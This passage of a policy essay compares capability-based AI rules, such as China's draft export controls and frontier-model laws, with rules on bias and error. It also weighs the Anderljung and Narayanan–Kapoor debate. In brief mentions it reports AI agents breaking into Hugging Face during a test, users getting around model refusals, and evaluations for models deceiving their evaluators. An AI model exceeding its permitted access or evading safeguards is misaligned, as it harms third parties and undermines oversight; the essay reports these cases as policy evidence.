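The first threshold is the same as the one in Biden's order and California's SB 53. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by October 20. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four recent Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters.

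A model can pass the second threshold without passing the first because many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only a small part of the model for each token. Suppose a model has 2.4 trillion parameters, uses 95 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate, training takes:

6 × (95 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations

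If the model used all its parameters for every token, the figure would be about 4.3 × 10^26. A parameter threshold therefore covers models that a compute threshold misses. But the number of parameters is a design choice, as ChinaTalk points out, so a developer could keep a model just under two trillion.

The third condition is the vaguest because the draft doesn't name a ranking body, and the rankings may measure overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. A model could need a licence because it was among the ten safest or the ten most efficiently trained. This makes sense as a way to protect China's best technology, but much less sense as a way to contain dangerous models.

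Other entries in the draft do concern dangerous abilities. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Technology that helps people find software flaws would need an export licence, presumably because defenders also use it. The criteria for AI agents include how many steps they can carry out and how often they succeed, so a more reliable agent would be more likely to need a licence.

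### Safety or competition

The Commerce Ministry says its proposed export controls are meant to ensure safety. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry's warning that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use such technology to threaten national security. The ministry also wants AI to remain under human control. These reasons fit the entry on malicious code well.

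They are a poor fit for the entry on large models. A company that published a model's weights, the riskiest way to release it, would qualify for an automatic licence. ChinaTalk suggests the draft gives companies a reason to publish large models quickly, before the rule is final. Foreigners could also keep using a restricted model through a website or an app, though a company would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's own computers. The US order in June, by contrast, had cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5.

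The same proposal covers solar panel technology, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) finds that the solar industry would face the strictest controls of the three industries covered. This suggests that the government was trying to protect industries in which China leads or is catching up. But a July column in Business Standard reasonably argues that officials may have had real security concerns, since they were willing to restrict cheap models that had spread China's economic influence abroad. The draft later weakened that argument by including exceptions for online use and published weights.

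ChinaTalk likewise treats the entry on large models as mainly about intellectual property and the cyber entries as mainly about state security. It also notes that Xi Jinping sees the two aims as connected. The government may therefore not have had to choose between them.

### What was in force by December 2026

The public could comment on the draft until November 15, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer was still calling it a proposal on December 3. But one part has been binding since October 16, and it requires companies to register before they transfer any of the 40 technologies abroad, license them for use abroad or let a foreign company take control of them. Such a foreign takeover would resemble Meta's $2 billion deal to buy Manus, a start-up founded in China. China's planning agency ordered Meta to undo that purchase in April 2026.

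Registration is a reporting duty, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that it is not a licence. It is the only binding Chinese measure covered here that applies to a general-purpose model because of its capability. If the government adopts the draft, a licence requirement for large models and a ban on the malicious-code technology will replace registration. The draft would then be a capability rule in much the same sense as the Cold War limits on fast computers.

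Within China, no rule described here stops a company from building or releasing a model because it is too capable. A chatbot must pass the content review, but a strong model can pass as easily as a weak one if its answers are acceptable. Business Standard reports that legal scholars have discussed a law that might let Beijing keep frontier systems inside China or withhold them from the public. Withholding them from the public would go much further than the export catalogue, because it would also affect Chinese users.

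## How rules about capability differ from rules about bias and error

Under China's draft export rules, an AI agent that succeeded more often would be more likely to need a licence, while New York City requires employers to audit their hiring tools in case the tools work badly. Other rules differ in similar ways, though few match one column of this table in every row.

| | Capability rule | Bias and error rule |
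|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute or a test result | Use in a decision about a person, such as hiring |
| When the state acts | Usually before anyone is hurt | Often after people complain, though some laws require checks first |
| Who is protected | The public, including people who never use the system | The people whom the system judges |
| Available evidence | Tests of what a model can do, and forecasts | Records of past decisions |
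| Who bears the duty | Mostly the developer or exporter | Mostly the organisation that uses the system, and sometimes its supplier |
| Remedy | Restrict access or add safeguards | Correct the decision, compensate the person or fix the system |
| If the system improves | The rule still applies and may become stricter | There is less to correct |

What triggers a rule largely determines who must comply with it. An employer knows when it uses a program to choose staff, while a developer knows how much computing power it used to train a model. According to Caputo, a practical reason to place the duties for frontier models on their developers is that large companies can bear the cost better than users can.

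The two kinds of rule also protect different people. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool can challenge that decision. But if the release of a risky AI model raises everyone's chance of dying in an attack by one in a million, nobody can show that it harmed them in particular. So officials usually have to enforce capability rules, and the frontier laws in New York and Illinois don't let private citizens sue.

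The remedies differ because compensation and a new decision can repair much of the harm from a wrongful rejection, but they can't undo a pandemic. The threat of damages is also a weaker deterrent when the harm would exceed what the company is worth. A developer worth $10 billion that caused $1 trillion of harm could pay for at most 1% of it. Kolt (2024) argues more generally that AI developers are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause, and that competition pushes them to build more powerful systems regardless of the consequences.

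The last row of the table restates the counterfactual test.

### Why bias is easier to prove than the risk of a catastrophe

An auditor can test a tool for bias by counting its recorded decisions. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women. With 100 applicants of each sex, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so the auditor can't be sure that the tool favours men. With 1,000 of each, chance would produce such a gap less than once in ten million times. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how policymakers have spent the past decade designing their methods around predictive systems like this one, in areas such as employment, credit, housing and public benefits.

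There is no such record for AI catastrophes. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of *n* years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 10% a year, the chance of 30 such years is only about 4%, so 30 years without a catastrophe would be fairly good evidence that the true risk is lower. Ruling out a risk of 1% a year with the same confidence would take about 315 years without a catastrophe, and AI models change greatly in a single year.

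Capability tests fill part of this gap. The chance of a catastrophic attack depends on whether a model has the necessary ability, whether an attacker can use it, and whether the attack succeeds. Testers can measure the ability, as Anthropic did when Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws. The other two depend on safeguards, defences and people's choices, so officials have to forecast them. Anderljung and colleagues add that a model's ability should be compared with what an attacker could do without the model. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little danger.

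The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can make such forecasts reliably. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they point out that an insurer can price car insurance from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

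Differences that large can reverse a decision. For example, a restriction that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion loss is worth it if the chance of the loss is above 0.1%. A forecaster who puts the chance at 1% will support the restriction, and one who puts it at 0.01% will oppose it, even if they agree about everything else.

This affects who should have to prove what. It is reasonable to expect a rejected applicant or a regulator to show a disparity before the employer has to justify it, because the data exist. If a government had to show a catastrophe before it could restrict a model, it would act too late. So it has to accept weaker evidence or make the developer show that the model is safe. The EU uses a mild version of the second approach, presuming that a model above its compute threshold is powerful until the developer shows otherwise. But no developer can prove that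 nobody will ever misuse its model, so a strict version could block almost any release.

Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions need a better justification than a contested forecast, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject. *Radical Optionality* argues against waiting for certainty, because governments will need years to build institutions that can oversee very powerful AI. This is a good argument for hiring experts and collecting information now, but a weaker one for banning a particular model.

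### The case for regulating models

Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that rules for particular sectors would leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed. Such rules work when a regulator can identify the users in advance, as with hospitals or banks. Frontier models are different for three reasons:

- **Developers may not know what a model can do.** Its overall performance improves fairly smoothly as training grows, but a particular skill may appear suddenly, though researchers dispute this. Users can also find new abilities after release, for example by asking a model to reason step by step or connecting it to other software.
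- **Safeguards may fail.** A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals.
- **Models spread quickly.** Running a model costs far less than training it, so many more people can misuse one than can build one. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them online.

Together, these problems could let criminals get a dangerous ability before the developer knows about it. The paper therefore proposes rules that begin during development and cover models that could be dangerous, even if nobody has shown that they are. How a company may release a model would depend on test results. A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology would need no extra restrictions, but a company should not release an assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order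 its manufacture.

The proposal is more cautious about licensing than its critics sometimes suggest. It reserves licences for the highest-risk activities, where other methods seem inadequate, and warns that requiring them for the models of 2023 could have been excessive. It also accepts that regulation can strengthen established companies, a concern that applies to the paper itself because some of its contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

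Events in 2026 supported parts of this argument. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no customer was using the model, so a rule on customers' uses would not have applied.

### The case for regulating uses and building resilience

The British government took the opposite position in 2022, writing in a policy paper that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" (quoted in Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). ChatGPT then led people to doubt this approach, and Britain set up an institute to study the risks of advanced models but did not regulate their development.

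Narayanan and Kapoor defend a version of the British position. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it may have very large effects, as electricity did, but that people will adopt it gradually and can keep control of it. In their view, whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which the model often lacks. A fraudster might use a model to collect public information about an employee and write her a persuasive email. Marketing staff do the same things lawfully, so restrictions tight enough to stop the fraudster would also obstruct them.

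The main defences should therefore be outside the AI model. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training protect employees from malicious messages, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders to help prevent biological attacks. These measures build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Anderljung and colleagues also support DNA screening, but as an addition to rules on models.

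Narayanan and Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, because the methods for building it are widely known, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore a licence requirement. They also argue that if everyone depends on a few approved models, a single flaw could expose every user, as happened with Microsoft Windows when computer worms spread in the 2000s. Defenders would also lose tools for finding weaknesses in their own systems.

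They prefer sector-specific rules for accidents and cite self-driving cars as an example. American regulators could revoke a company's licence, and Cruise fell behind its more careful rival, Waymo, partly because it lost a licence. They admit that regulation worked less well for social media, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

They also think catastrophic loss of control is unlikely, because an organisation would test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them instead, the organisation would not give it more important work. The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this argument, because those agents broke into another company even though nobody had trusted them with an important task. But the damage was far from catastrophic, and better security at Hugging Face might have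 prevented it.

The journalist Derek Thompson found their view of the economy more convincing than their view of safety. He argued that AI has dangerous abilities its own developers did not foresee, and that this could justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

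1. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, rather than harm that has happened.
2. It burdens the people who make a tool instead of those who misuse it.
3. It bypasses the normal process of making policy, for example through an emergency order.

The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. The order against Claude Fable 5, issued the next month, had all three.

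*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. This is true, but the argument about misuse doesn't depend on gradual arrival. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can use a new model immediately, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Their main objection to restrictions is that models with published weights are only months behind the best closed ones.

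A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them well. Anthropic's partners spent the spring of 2026 using Mythos to find and fix flaws before the public had a comparable model. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They also concede that the US government is bad at passing budgets and coordinating many agencies, which resilience requires. A supporter of capability rules can fairly reply that defences won't protect anyone unless they are funded. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that a restriction without those defences is worse, because the damage will be greater once cheaper training makes the restriction useless.

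The disagreement is therefore largely about how long a restriction can delay the spread of a capability and what defenders would do with the time. Delay helps most when defenders can fix a weakness quickly, as they can with many software flaws. A short delay helps less against a new pathogen if a vaccine would take longer than the delay to develop and distribute.

### Cases that blur the distinction

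Misuse and error can both cause severe harm, so neither the presence of harm nor its severity distinguishes capability rules from rules on bias and error. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The car was dangerous because its software performed poorly. A government can sensibly require a licence before a company puts such a car on the road, so a licensing requirement is not always a capability rule.

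Greater capability can also make discrimination worse. An employer that wanted to avoid hiring Muslims could ask a model to guess each applicant's religion from a CV, and a more accurate model would exclude more Muslims. A ban on this is still a bias and error rule, because it forbids only unfair decisions.

The same test can serve both kinds of rule. Anderljung and colleagues propose testing whether a model does what people intend, and these tests would cover false statements and toxic content as well as attempts to deceive its evaluators. However, officials may draw opposite conclusions from the same score. A high score on a biology exam would help a company show that its medical assistant is accurate enough to sell, but would give a regulator worried about pathogens a reason to look more closely.

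Loss of control is the hardest case because a "better" model may be more skilled, which would make it harder to stop if it disobeyed, or more obedient, which would make it less likely to disobey but more useful to a criminal.

A company can satisfy a rule about bias and error by making its system accurate and fair, but a capability rule may still require it to limit who can use the system or add safeguards.

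### Whether fear of catastrophe draws attention from bias

Some critics argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm AI is already doing, and that this suits technology companies. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched discrimination, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophes.

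Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction. Depending on the group, the headlines were about threats to humanity's existence, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated AI's risks on some or all of three measures: whether AI could cause a harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

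The headlines about existential threats made people take those threats more seriously, raising ratings of AI's ability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. This result did not recur in the larger third experiment, where people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

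This is good evidence against a simple version of the charge, that readers who start to worry about extinction stop worrying about bias. It is much weaker evidence about lawmakers. A survey participant can worry about both without giving anything up, but a legislature has limited time, staff and money, and lobbyists compete for all of them. Five headlines are also a much weaker influence than years of campaigning. A better test would track how much time committees spend on each subject and how many investigators agencies assign to it.

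Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public campaigns, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more. This is another reason to doubt that public attention has shifted mainly to catastrophe.

Critics who say that concern about catastrophe distracts governments from bias can point to laws in the EU and the US. The EU delayed its rules on hiring tools while its rules on powerful models took effect, and Colorado repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination weeks before Illinois enacted a law on frontier models. But the EU delayed its rules partly because technical standards were late. The White House attacked Colorado's law but also opposed Utah's frontier bill, so it seems more hostile to state regulation than distracted by catastrophic risk.

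### Which risks AI laws and proposals cover

Counting laws by subject could show where governments have focused. The largest attempt is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which classifies more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, a collection of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar texts kept by the research centre CSET. The map uses the collection as of March 23, 2026.

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify over 950 documents by the risks they covered. This followed a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents.

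In a version covering about 1,000 documents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found these subjects at the top and bottom of its list:

| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Risks from several AI agents interacting |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation |
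| Loss of privacy | Centralisation of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

"Lack of capability or robustness" means that a system does not work reliably, so AI not being capable enough is one of the most common concerns in these documents. Neither dangerous capabilities nor discrimination is in the top or bottom five. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the documents covered companies that develop AI and companies that deploy it nearly equally.

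These rankings are only a rough guide. Most of the documents come from the US federal government, and one document can count towards several risks. The language model also tended to mark a risk as covered when a text only used governance vocabulary. Many of the documents are proposals that never became law, and a bill that died in committee can count as much as an export ban, so the rankings do not show which risks governments have restricted most.

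*Most AI governance doesn't govern* tries to measure which risks governance instruments cover and how strongly they address them. Its author scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and other instruments on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 (not mentioned) to 3 (covered by enforceable provisions). The average score was 0.64. One person's scores are weak evidence, but they suggest that many instruments mention risks without doing much about them. The strongest coverage of risks from frontier models came from companies' voluntary policies.
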